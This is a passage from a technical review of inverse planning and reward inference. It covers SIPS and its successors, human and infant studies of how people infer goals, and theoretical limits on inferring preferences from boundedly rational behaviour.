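On two of the larger tasks, the standard method took a long time and did no better than chance. On Taxi, which is small enough for value iteration to work, the standard method later overtook SIPS. By three-quarters of the way through, it ranked the true goal first in 92% of problems, compared with 67% for SIPS.

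Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a more accurate rival than inverse reinforcement learning, a plan recognition method that measures how much longer the agent's path has become than the best path to each goal. It was usually more accurate than SIPS too, but it has to find a new optimal plan for every goal at every step. On Intrusion Detection this took more than five minutes a step, compared with about half a minute for SIPS. The main advantage of SIPS is therefore speed, at least when the agent's mistakes are recoverable.

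The imperfect paths in these tests came from simulated agents that planned exactly as SIPS assumes, which makes the task easier. As a partial check, five people each produced 30 paths. Three-quarters of the way through these paths, SIPS ranked the right goal first in 79% of cases in the gem task and 73% in Block Words, so it did not depend on agents fitting its model exactly. A wrong assumption about how agents estimate distance did more damage, cutting accuracy in Block Words from 77% to 33%.

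### When the plan fails

SIPS has its clearest advantage when an agent makes a mistake it cannot undo. In one example, an agent in the maze wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. It should first collect two keys at the bottom of the maze. Instead, it uses its only key on the nearest of these doors and can no longer reach the gem.

SIPS gave the blue gem the highest probability when the agent turned towards the door, two steps before it used up the key and early enough for a helper to intervene. SIPS can infer the goal this early because the agents it simulates also plan only part of the way, so some of them make the same mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning settled on the red gem, which was quicker to reach, and stayed with it. The plan-recognition method assumes that the agent can still reach every goal, so once the key was gone, it again gave all three gems equal probability.

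In a second example, the agent walks part of the way to a door, then turns back to fetch another key that it needs for the blue gem. Under the Boltzmann rule, undoing a few steps is an ordinary mistake, so inverse reinforcement learning kept a high probability on the yellow gem. SIPS switched to the blue gem, because an agent that follows its plans has little reason to turn back unless it has made a new plan.

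Zhi-Xuan and colleagues picked these examples, all from a single task, to illustrate the effect. The examples also needed rejuvenation and three times as many hypotheses per goal, while the accuracy and speed figures in the table come from runs without rejuvenation. The method's speed and its ability to cope with failure were therefore shown in two different configurations. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 thesis reports that SIPS now runs faster than real time with hundreds of possible goals.

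### Goals from an open-ended set

Even with short plans, the observer's work is proportional to the number of goals times the planning budget times the number of steps. With 800 goals, a budget of 100 and twelve steps, that is nearly a million steps of search. People watching a friend walk to the kitchen seem to think of only a few possible goals, not 800, and discard those that stop making sense.

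In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) built a version of SIPS that works this way. They tested it on a harder form of Block Words, in which the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks could spell. Depending on the blocks, there were 145 to 807 such words.

The program proposes possible goals based on the parts that the agent has already achieved. It completes the tower of blocks that the agent has just built into a word, using statistics on which letters tend to follow one another in English. Suppose the agent has stacked an "i" on an "n" on a "k". The program may then propose "pink". If the agent next puts a "t" on top of the "p", letter statistics alone would still favour "pink", because "ink" is still in place. But an agent that wanted to spell "pink" would not cover the block it needed next, so inverse planning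 sharply lowers the probability of "pink" and the program drops it.

After each action, the program proposes a few new words and calculates how likely each would make all the agent's actions so far. It multiplies this likelihood by the word's prior probability and divides by the probability of proposing that word. Without the division, words the program is more likely to propose would get credit twice. The program also reweights its older guesses by how well they explain the latest action, then resamples the collection to a fixed size and merges duplicates. It again uses the Boltzmann rule to calculate the likelihood of an action, with costs from a limited search.

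| Method | Time per action | Average probability given to the true word |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference over all the words | 7.31 s | 0.153 |
| Open-ended version, 2 hypotheses | 0.08 s | 0.177 |
| Open-ended version, 50 hypotheses | 0.95 s | 0.178 |
| Proposals only, without inverse planning | 0.003 s | 0.146 |

None of the methods often gave the correct word a high probability, although a random guess among hundreds of words would be right less than 1% of the time. The open-ended version did slightly better than exact inference and, with two hypotheses, took about a ninetieth of the time. This is possible because exact inference is exact only for the word frequencies and planning model it assumes. If these are somewhat wrong, a method that favours words the towers already suggest can do better.

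With only two hypotheses, different runs on the same evidence gave very different answers, which the averages do not show. The standard deviation in the probability of the true word was 0.22, compared with 0.05 for fifty hypotheses. A program also cannot consider a word that it never proposes. In one round the target was "chump", but the order in which the blocks were placed suggested "jump" and "hump". Exact inference gave "chump" a reasonable probability after ten actions, while the two-hypothesis version mostly missed it until the twelfth and last. An assistant that relied on such proposals would be slowest to recognise unusual goals.

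### Goals as programs

Some goals are more complex than a word or a gem. Someone tidying a kitchen may want the utensils upright in the pot and in order of size, whatever the utensils are. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents a goal like this as a short Python program. The program takes a description of the objects in a scene and returns a task for a robot's planner. The task can include an order of steps and conditions to maintain during them. Because the program refers to "utensils" and "size", the robot can apply it in a kitchen with different utensils.

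Nobody can list all possible programs, so a vision-language model (a neural network that works with images and text) proposes some after receiving one to three demonstrations. The robot's planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstrations would have been if that program were the person's goal.

Scoring starts by checking that the demonstration completes the proposed task. The planner then looks for other ways of doing the same task, since a detour suggests an extra goal only if a more direct route was available. The score also depends on how much the program would restrict the person's movements. Suppose a person puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. If only one in fifty of the efficient ways to move the mug would keep it upright, then the demonstration is about fifty times as likely under a program that includes "keep it upright" as under one that doesn't.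 The vision-language model receives the scores and a list of faults and revises its proposals, and after several rounds the robot uses the best one. The scores compare only the programs that the model proposed, so they are a rough substitute for a true posterior.

In a simulated world of coloured shapes, the researchers compared the full method with a version in which the vision-language model revised its programs without the planner's scores. The figures show how often the resulting behaviour achieved the demonstrator's goal in a new scene.

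| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as moving the largest circle to a corner | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| With conditions, counting or ordering | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Two more demonstrations nearly doubled the success rate with the planner but hardly improved it without. The planner could presumably use each additional demonstration to reject programs that had fitted the first.

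Zandonati and colleagues then tried four long tasks with a real robot arm. The method found the right goal for three of them from a single demonstration. In new scenes, its plans would have achieved the goal 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the figure after three demonstrations was 10%. These figures don't count the times the arm missed or dropped something while carrying out a plan. Four tasks are too few to estimate the success rate with any precision.

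Checking whether the demonstration completes the task makes scoring fast, but it gives up SIPS's main strength, which is inferring goals from failed attempts. If someone holds a mug over a coaster, then gets distracted and puts it elsewhere, the method rules out the coaster as a goal. It can still handle an early mistake, such as putting the mug in the wrong place, if the person eventually moves it to the coaster.

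### What people still have to supply

All of these methods start from things that somebody wrote down or chose beforehand.

| Method | Model of the world | Possible goals | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks | Map, sight lines and parking spots | A strength of desire for each of three trucks | Roughly equal |
| SIPS | What each action requires and changes | A list of 3 to 20 | Equal |
| Open-ended SIPS | How blocks stack | Words in a dictionary | Word frequencies, evened out |
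| Rational Inverse Reasoning | A planner for picking up, moving and placing objects | Programs that use a supplied set of spatial relations | Whatever the vision-language model tends to propose |

The later methods need less of this done by hand. A dictionary is easier to obtain than a list of what a particular person might want, and a vision-language model already contains much knowledge about what people do in kitchens. But the model is harder to inspect. You can look up the prior for "chump" in a table of word frequencies, while it is hard to find out which household goals a vision-language model would never propose.

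An incomplete set of goals does more harm than a poor prior, which further evidence can correct, as it did for the observer in the office where only one person in ten wanted tea. The posterior probabilities of the listed goals always add up to one, so if the right goal is missing, the observer divides all the probability among wrong ones. Suppose the person in the corridor wants neither drink and is heading for a fire exit beyond the tea urn. After two steps to the left, the observer is 98% sure of tea, and becomes more certain with every further step towards the urn.

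## How people infer goals, and how closely the models match them

Inverse planning is both a method for machines and a theory of how people infer goals. If the theory is roughly right, a program that uses inverse planning should give each goal about the same probability as people do when they see the same scene. Psychologists have tested this mainly with short animations. They usually report the result as a correlation, r, which is 1 when the program's ratings rise and fall exactly in step with people's and 0 when the two are unrelated.

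### Figures in a maze

In their 2009 maze experiments, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people a dot moving around a walled area with three marked spots, A, B and C. They told the viewers that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the spots. Each of the 99 clips paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each spot was to be the goal.

The most informative clips had a gap in the wall. The dot could have taken a shortcut to B through the gap, but it went around the end of the wall. By then its latest steps led equally well to A and B, yet people rated A nearly twice as likely, seemingly because the dot had not taken the shortcut.

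In one of two further experiments, 16 people watched a longer path and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment. In the other, 23 people watched a dot make up to four complete trips and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If every trip had passed through the same out-of-the-way square, people expected the next one to do the same. The table shows how well four models matched people's average ratings.

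| What the model assumes | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The cue in the last row involves almost no planning, yet it did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment. In most clips the dot took an obvious path to one spot, so all the models made similar predictions. The cue's large errors were in the clips with a gap, so the evidence for inverse planning in that experiment comes from a small share of the clips. The third experiment distinguishes the models much more clearly, although the cue was not designed to predict routes and the researchers had to extend it.

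No single version of inverse planning matched people's ratings best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that viewers choose whichever kind of goal best explains the movements they see. They calculated how well each model explained the movements, and in every experiment the model that explained them best also matched people's ratings best. They made their suggestion to account for a puzzling result in their own data, so it needs testing on new data.

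### Beliefs, help and hindrance

In the 2017 food-truck study, Baker and colleagues asked 16 people to rate how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far parking spot. They then compared these ratings with the model's in 73 scenarios. The full model's desire ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with people's. A simplified version in which the student always knew where the trucks were reached only 0.72 for desires and did no better than chance on beliefs. Another version, in which walking took no effort, did about as badly.

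The model matches people's ratings less precisely than the 0.91 suggests. The scenarios fell into seven types, such as walking straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the model's finer predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings, but those ratings hardly varied, so there was little left to predict.

In a second experiment, 176 participants had to work out where three food carts were by watching someone look for lunch. They knew how the person ranked the carts and that the top two might be closed. When the person saw the first spot, went on to the second and then returned to the first, most participants, like the model, inferred that the favourite cart was at the second spot but closed, and that the second choice was at the first.

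People can also tell whether one agent is trying to help another. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), gave a large figure the following reward:

reward = w × (the small figure's expected reward) − (the large figure's own cost of moving)

A helper has a positive w and a hinderer a negative one. The planner computes whether pushing, blocking or moving boulders would help or hinder in a given maze, so the formula does not need to specify these actions. Twenty adults watched 96 clips and chose whether the large figure wanted a flower, wanted a tree, or meant to help or hinder the small figure.

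Both studies included a rival model that went straight from features of the movement to a judgement, with weights fitted to people's answers.

| What people judged | Inverse planning | Movement cues |
|---|---|---|
| How much the student liked each truck | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| What the student had expected | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Where the hidden carts were | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Large figure wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
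| Large figure wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Large figure is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Large figure is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Cues worked slightly better for identifying which object a figure was heading for, but much worse for telling whether one figure was helping or hindering another, because a push can do either. They also transferred badly, with a correlation of only 0.42 when Ullman and colleagues fitted the cue model to scenes without a movable boulder and tested it on scenes with one.

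The inverse planning model also failed to match people's judgments in some cases. In one clip, the large figure pushed the small one a step towards the flower and then went to the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping. The model did not, because the small figure was already close to the flower and an efficient helper would not have made the effort. People apparently count an action as helping even when it makes little difference.

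### When the agent makes a mistake

The figures in these studies mostly moved sensibly, but *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested what people infer when an agent makes mistakes. It added two kinds of error to the SIPS agent, which plans a few steps, acts and plans again. The agent sometimes carries out an action it did not intend, and it sometimes confuses its goal with a similar one, for example by stacking blocks to spell "paer" instead of "pear".

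The model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people watching the gem maze, and at 0.86 with those of 27 people watching Block Words. In one maze clip, the agent used a key on the wrong door and could no longer reach the red gem. People recognised at that moment that it wanted the red gem, even though they could see it would fail. A Boltzmann model's inferences shifted towards the yellow gem, which needed no key. When the blocks spelled "paer", people inferred "pear", while the Boltzmann model rated words like "reap", which took fewer moves to spell from there, as more likely.

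The advantage depended on the type of mistake. In Block Words, the Boltzmann model matched people well even when the agent had planned badly, probably because the mistakes took only one or two moves to correct, and random noise can account for mistakes that small.

Alanqary and colleagues also asked people whether they had seen a mistake. When there was one, 81% noticed it in the maze and 70% in Block Words. In Block Words, people correctly identified an unintended action only 20% of the time, though they could often work out the goal anyway.

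### Infants and toddlers

Some of these expectations appear before children can talk. Psychologists usually measure what babies expect by how long they look, since babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them. In the 1990s György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed babies simple shapes moving towards a goal. Infants expect an agent to go around an obstacle in its way, and to go straight to its goal when there is none, according to Liu's (2021) summary of this line of work. *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) reports a similar expectation at six months.

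By ten months, babies can also use effort to judge how much an agent wants something. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed babies an agent that reached two goals equally often but worked harder for one of them. MIT's *How badly do you want something* illustrates one version, in which a red ball decides whether to leap over an obstacle to reach a blue cartoon character. The babies then expected the agent to prefer the goal it had worked harder for, which they could not have inferred from how often it reached each one. The result held whether the researchers varied the height, width or steepness of the path.

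Alanqary and colleagues cite 2006 work by Warneken and Tomasello as evidence that eighteen-month-old children allow for other people's errors when inferring what those people want, and so can help them.

These findings fit inverse planning, but they do not show that babies think about minds. Gergely and Csibra proposed that infants relate an action only to a goal and the physical surroundings, and can infer any one of the three from the other two. Children would begin to consider the agent's beliefs later in development. The infant studies also test the direction of an expectation, such as which goal the agent should prefer, and do not provide the detailed ratings that made it possible to compare models in adults.

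### Plans that are easy to predict

Adults depart from inverse planning when there are many ways to reach a goal. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) describes a robot that collects parts to make either an orange or a green key. There are several copies of some parts, so the robot can make each key in several ways.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot has walked ten steps and could finish the orange key in four more or the green key in eight. With a different choice of parts, it could have made the orange key in nine steps total, while the green key takes at least eighteen. A perfect observer concludes that the robot wants the green key, because a robot that wanted the orange one would have wasted five steps. People often say orange in such cases, because the orange key is nearly finished and they may not have noticed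 the shorter route.

Nakahashi and Yamada showed 47 adults in Japan part of an agent's path and asked them to rate four items that the agent might be making. Full inverse planning had a correlation of 0.77 with the average ratings, compared with 0.92 for a model that gave extra weight to plans with little left to do. The full model did worse the more kinds of part the agent still had to collect, but the other model did not.

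The researchers chose the nine tasks so that the two models would disagree, so the results show how people judge goals in such cases but not how often such cases arise. The averages also hide large differences between people, some of whom matched full inverse planning better than the alternative. The full model averaged only 0.51 against individual ratings, and the alternative reached 0.74 when the researchers fitted the strength of the bias to each person.

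### People who seem to follow a script

In all the models so far, the observer is looking for a goal. Ullman and Bass, in *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People* (2024), question whether people always do this. When a barista asks "do you want milk with that?", the customer does not usually wonder what beliefs and desires led to the question. According to Ullman and Bass, someone acting automatically is following a script and has no goals or beliefs to infer.

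In one survey, 2,962 people in the United States estimated what share of their interactions over the past week involved someone who seemed to be acting from a script. The average was about 45%, but the answers clustered around 30% and 70%. Many of the examples involved shops and call centres, but some involved spouses murmuring agreement while looking at a phone. The estimates depend on memory, and routine encounters are easy to forget. They also measure how other people seemed, and nobody checked whether those people were acting automatically.

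In a second study, 1,566 people watched clips from a set of 90 online videos, and about a fifth of these participants rated how automatic the speakers seemed. When Ullman and Bass split these raters into random halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.94. Ratings of how engaging, convincing or likeable a speaker was did not track these judgements. People therefore agree closely on who seems automatic, and they are not simply judging how dull a speaker is.

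In *Teaching Without Thinking*, Bass, Espinoza and colleagues (2024) studied what makes behaviour seem scripted. They filmed a masked teacher giving feedback to three groups of students, then dubbed different words over the same footage. Among 60 viewers, those who heard her repeat the same advice to every group rated her as more automatic than those who heard her give each group different advice. Another set of viewers rated the quality of the repeated advice 4.0 out of 9 on average, while people who saw only one of its three clips rated it 6.3.

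The repetition mattered less when people had another explanation for it. Bass and colleagues told roughly half of 203 viewers that a substitute had set the project and had given all the students unclear instructions. These viewers rated the teacher as less automatic and better at teaching than the other viewers did. This looks like the reasoning that inverse planning describes, in which one explanation for an action becomes less likely when there is a better one. An observer could make the same inference with Bayes' rule if the explanations it considered included "following a script". The studies therefore challenge the assumption that every action comes from a goal more than they challenge the idea that people weigh explanations.

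The line between scripts and goals is not always clear. Ullman and Bass acknowledge that a planning model can treat a social norm as a constraint on how someone pursues a goal. Recognizing scripts and inferring goals may also be connected in development. *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning* (Bass, Colantonio and colleagues, 2025) links that sensitivity to theory of mind as well. A script may be enough to predict what someone will do next, and an algorithm called ROTE uses this idea.

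### A description of what people compute

A common objection is that nobody could do these calculations in their head, because the food-truck model tracks every combination of desires and beliefs, and most viewers answer within seconds. Baker and colleagues reply that their model describes what people compute and leaves open how they do it. For example, an abacus and a pocket calculator both add, but they go through different steps.

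They suggest an easier procedure for the food trucks. A viewer could first treat all the student's possible beliefs as equally likely and infer his desires from the whole path, then use those desires to work out what he had probably expected at the start. The inferences about beliefs and desires would still depend on each other, but the viewer would never have to consider all the combinations at once.

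It is also unclear whether people use a theory of how others plan or imagine themselves in the other person's place and work out what they themselves would do. The maze results fit both accounts. Baker and colleagues propose measuring how each observer plans and testing whether this predicts how that observer interprets others. Liu notes that three-month-olds with no experience of reaching for objects are unsure whether a reach is intentional, which would make sense if infants rely partly on their own experience.

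The reply answers the objection that the calculations are too hard, but it does not explain Nakahashi and Yamada's results. Their participants gave different answers from the full model, so the model was wrong about what they computed as well as how. Researchers could repair the model by giving the observer limited planning too, but they would have to specify those limits in advance. If they chose the limits afterwards to fit each experiment, almost any pattern of judgements could count as inverse planning.

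### What an engineer can take from the match

The results give engineers some reason to build inverse planning into machines that work with people. Adults make consistent inferences from a few seconds of movement in mazes they have never seen, and a planner with a short list of goals reproduces most of those inferences. A machine that reasons this way should often reach conclusions that its users find natural. Engineers could also use such a model to estimate what people will infer from a robot's movements. The key example suggests that a robot may mislead the people watching it when it takes an efficient route that isn't obvious to them.

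A program can closely match people's inferences and still be wrong about the agent's goals, because the correlations only compare it with human observers, who could be wrong too. Researchers also tuned the programs to agree with people, for instance by choosing the value of β that best fitted people's ratings. In the first food-truck experiment, they left five of the 78 scenarios out of the analysis because no rational agent would have behaved as the agent did in them.

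Baker and colleagues point out that people may overestimate how rational others are. A model of a rational agent could then describe very well what human observers expect, but describe poorly how the people they observe act. A colleague who watched the tea drinker's daily detour to the noticeboard might wrongly infer a taste for coffee, just as a program would.

To measure accuracy, researchers need agents whose goals they know independently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues met this condition when they tested SIPS on paths made by people, but the tests were small and each task had only a handful of possible goals.

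## What behaviour cannot reveal about goals

An observer may be unable to tell what a person wants even with the right goal on its list of candidates, a good model of planning and unlimited time to watch. In the corridor, a coffee drinker with β = −1, who tends to choose the worse action, steps left exactly as often as a tea drinker with β = 1. An observer who starts out thinking these two descriptions equally likely will still think so after watching a thousand steps.

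Researchers usually require β to be positive, which rules out the perverse coffee drinker but leaves another ambiguity. Suppose a person values tea at 2 and coffee at 1 and chooses between them with β = 1. The Boltzmann rule, with values in place of costs, gives a 73% chance of tea. A person who values tea at 20 and coffee at 10 but has β = 0.1 also chooses tea 73% of the time, because the rule depends only on β multiplied by the value. The observer cannot distinguish a mild preference acted on fairly carefully from a strong one acted on carelessly. This is harmless if the observer only has to bring this person the right drink, but it matters if two people want the last cup of tea and the observer wants to give it to the one who cares more.

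### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, people often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this does not work for goals. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns that reward function into behaviour, biases included. They assume, unrealistically, that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, any reward function fits, because some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour.

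Some of the pairs that fit are absurd:

- The person wants nothing at all, and the planner produces their behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the most rewarding action. On this account, the smoker who wishes to quit wants every cigarette, and nobody ever makes a mistake.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they in fact do, and always takes the least rewarding action.

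Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner and a reward function fit a person's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function reproduces that behaviour. A program for the pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. But adding a few lines to that shortest program produces an absurd pair, such as one whose reward function returns 1 if an action is what the person would do and 0 otherwise. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour can be.

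A sensible pair of planner and reward function has an opposite that is almost as simple. If the reward function is negated and the planner negates it again, the behaviour stays the same, but everything the person wanted becomes something they wanted to avoid.

These steps rely on an ordinary programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer is one character long, but they would need to know the answer first. Counting running time as well as program length does not help either.

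Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that a preference for simplicity would count against the sensible pair, because that pair must include many judgements that the behaviour does not settle. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must specify how much of each price is bias. People in different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. The claim that simplicity counts against the sensible pair is a conjecture, and it would be hard to prove without already having a sensible pair to measure. The main conclusion does not depend on this claim, because even if the sensible pair were as simple as the absurd ones, the observer would still have no reason to choose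 it over its opposite.

If we assume nothing about the planner, then whatever a machine does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the machine's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### What an observer can add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer goals, an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational. Observation cannot supply these assumptions. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants. The practical question is which assumptions a machine should have.

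Watching someone in several environments eliminates some rival explanations of their behaviour, but it doesn't make assumptions unnecessary. If somebody moves the coffee machine so that both drinks are on the left, the tea drinker with β = 1 still tends to step left, while the coffee drinker with β = −1 now tends to step right. But a person with β = −1 who wants to get as far as possible from the tea urn is reliably bad at it, and behaves exactly like the tea drinker in every building because the two minus signs cancel. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that observing several environments narrows down the reward function, but that result takes the model of planning as given.

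Knowing what someone wanted on a few occasions is more useful. If a person orders tea and then walks towards the urn, the observer learns that this person tends to move towards what they want, and can use this to infer their goals on other days. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, point out that this only works if the person plans the same way across tasks. They consider this a strong assumption, because people may have rules of thumb for particular tasks. Somebody also has to know the person's goals on those few occasions, which often means judging what a person in that position would want.

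The observer can also assume that people make sensible use of limited time and memory, which is called *resource rationality*. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend this assumption as a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. It allows for a tea drinker who walks past the noticeboard out of habit, since habits save planning. It makes it unlikely that someone who walks to the urn every day hates tea, because limited time or memory would not explain that behaviour. SIPS uses a similar assumption, that agents plan only a few steps at a time. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubts about a related proposal, which explains biases as good solutions to our ancestors' problems. They thought it extremely difficult to carry out and objected that it treats evolution's goals as people's own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version needs only an account of people's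 mental limits, though that account still has to be accurate.

Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, because talking is also behaviour, and a person whose planner reverses everything would also say the reverse of what they want. Once the observer assumes that people mostly mean what they say, a request such as "the forks and knives" becomes very good evidence, though still imperfect, since people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) note in *Human irrationality* that if experimenters misjudge the biases in people's behaviour or in their reports about their own rewards, the data will not reveal the mistake. The study therefore used simulated people, whose rewards the researchers could set.

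An observer could look at how a machine, and perhaps one day a brain, reaches its decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. If her program estimates her chances from the cards and calls because she is likely to win, she wants the money. If it predicts from Bob's confident manner that she will probably lose, and calls for that reason, she wants to flatter Bob. Both programs produce the same call, but anyone who can read them can tell which goal she has. This works only if the reader knows what the parts of the program stand for, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

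### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Every working method makes some assumption about how people plan, and that assumption will be wrong in places. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

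Skalse and Abate worked out which errors an observer can make about how a person chooses actions and still infer the person's goals correctly. By their demanding standard, the inferred reward function must rank all possible policies correctly, whatever the person's true reward function is. An observer who assumes perfect planning fails if that assumption is even slightly wrong. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule can have the wrong β, provided the true one is positive, because this only rescales the inferred rewards. The true β can even depend on what the person wants, as it would for someone who takes more care over important goals. No other error is acceptable by this standard.

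The Boltzmann rule works for a much wider range of behaviour if the observer needs only the best policy and not the whole ranking. The person's mistakes can then follow any pattern, as long as the best action in each situation is also the most likely one. The tea drinker who sets off towards the noticeboard every morning fails to meet even this condition, because their most likely first step is in the wrong direction.

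Skalse and Abate also found that a mistake about what a person's actions lead to, or about how the person discounts future rewards, can do great damage however small it is. In an invented example of the discounting mistake, a person values a reward one minute away at 90% of its full worth, while the observer assumes 91%. Visits to the kitchen always last one minute. To the observer, a gain of 91 on entering the kitchen and a loss of 100 on leaving cancel out, so the inferred reward function may include both or neither. For the person, the loss would count as only 90, so the visit would be worth 1. If the gain and loss were a thousand times larger, the visit would be worth 1,000, which might outweigh everything the person really wants.

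Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to a maximum of 1. If an observer is even slightly wrong about how an agent discounts future rewards, or about the effects of actions, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions will be below 0.5. This holds for every standard model of behaviour. It also means that a reward function that worked perfectly in the environment where it was learned may fail in another where actions have different effects.

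These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, including very strange ones. An observer who considers only tea and coffee would never propose enormous gains and losses at the kitchen door. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) began with a worst case of their own, then asked what happens under more favourable conditions.

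In an example from Hong and colleagues, an action is any number between 0 and 1, and a single hidden number determines which actions the person finds rewarding. The person follows the Boltzmann rule except when the hidden number is very close to 0, when they are also strongly drawn to a tiny range of actions around one particular value. An action in that range is therefore strong evidence that the hidden number is close to 0, but an observer who relies on the Boltzmann rule misses this. Because the range is so narrow, the rule can still describe the person almost perfectly overall. Hong and colleagues proved that when actions vary continuously, a case like this exists for any set of observations and any assumed model. The gap between the model and the person can be arbitrarily small, and the squared error in the inferred reward will still be more than half the largest possible.

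Nobody would expect a real person's quirks to fall exactly on the actions that the observer happened to see. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked for conditions that prevent such cases, and found this limit:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The divergence here is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters. The limit requires that only one reward function fits the data best, and it also requires *strong log-concavity*. This means roughly that the probability of an action has a single peak as the reward changes and falls away from that peak at a minimum rate, c. For example, once someone comes to prefer chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never switch them back. Hong and colleagues found a simple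 navigation task that violates this condition, although most people's choices seem to meet it.

They then proved an upper bound on the divergence itself for people who misjudge what their actions do or who are short-sighted. In both cases the bound shrinks in proportion to the error, so improving the model eventually helps, but the bound can be too loose to be of practical use. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.95, it allows a divergence of up to 800, meaning that the model could on average give the person's actions a probability exp(800) times too small.

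The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, simulated people who were overconfident, short-sighted or still learning caused only small errors in the inferred reward when their behaviour was close to the assumed model. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The closer the observer's model was to a program trained to imitate these players, the more accurately the observer inferred where they were trying to land.

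In each of these tests, however, the reward function had just one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. That leaves little room for the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate exploit. They object that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward function, and that two reward functions with similar numbers can reward very different behaviour. Both sets of results can be true, because small modelling errors seem fairly safe when the observer chooses among a few plausible goals, but much less so when the observer allows for any reward function.

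### Biases that help, and biases learned from data

A bias can even help an observer who knows about it. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver in traffic with four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who looked seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward function, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who looked only three steps ahead also merged if speed was not very important, but otherwise went off the road to overtake. An observer who knew how far ahead this driver looked gained about half the information needed to identify the reward function.

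They also tested eight kinds of departure from perfect planning in small random environments. With enough observations, seven of them made a person's goals easier to infer than perfect planning did, at least at some strengths. Random error is the simplest example. A perfect planner always picks the better of two drinks, however small the difference, whereas a Boltzmann agent picks it more often when the difference is larger. How often the agent picks the better drink therefore shows how large the difference is, but only if the observer already knows β, which sets how random the agent's choices are. Otherwise, the observer can't tell a large difference from a careful chooser.

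When the observer used the Boltzmann rule for people who had some other bias, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept the starting probabilities. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further off, but the observer concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good. Assuming the right kind of bias was often enough, even with the wrong strength. Modelling short-sightedness as steep discounting helped even when the simulated person actually stopped planning after a fixed number of steps. All of these results came from simulations with exact calculations or simple driving tasks, so they show what good models of bias could achieve, but not that anyone has such models of real people.

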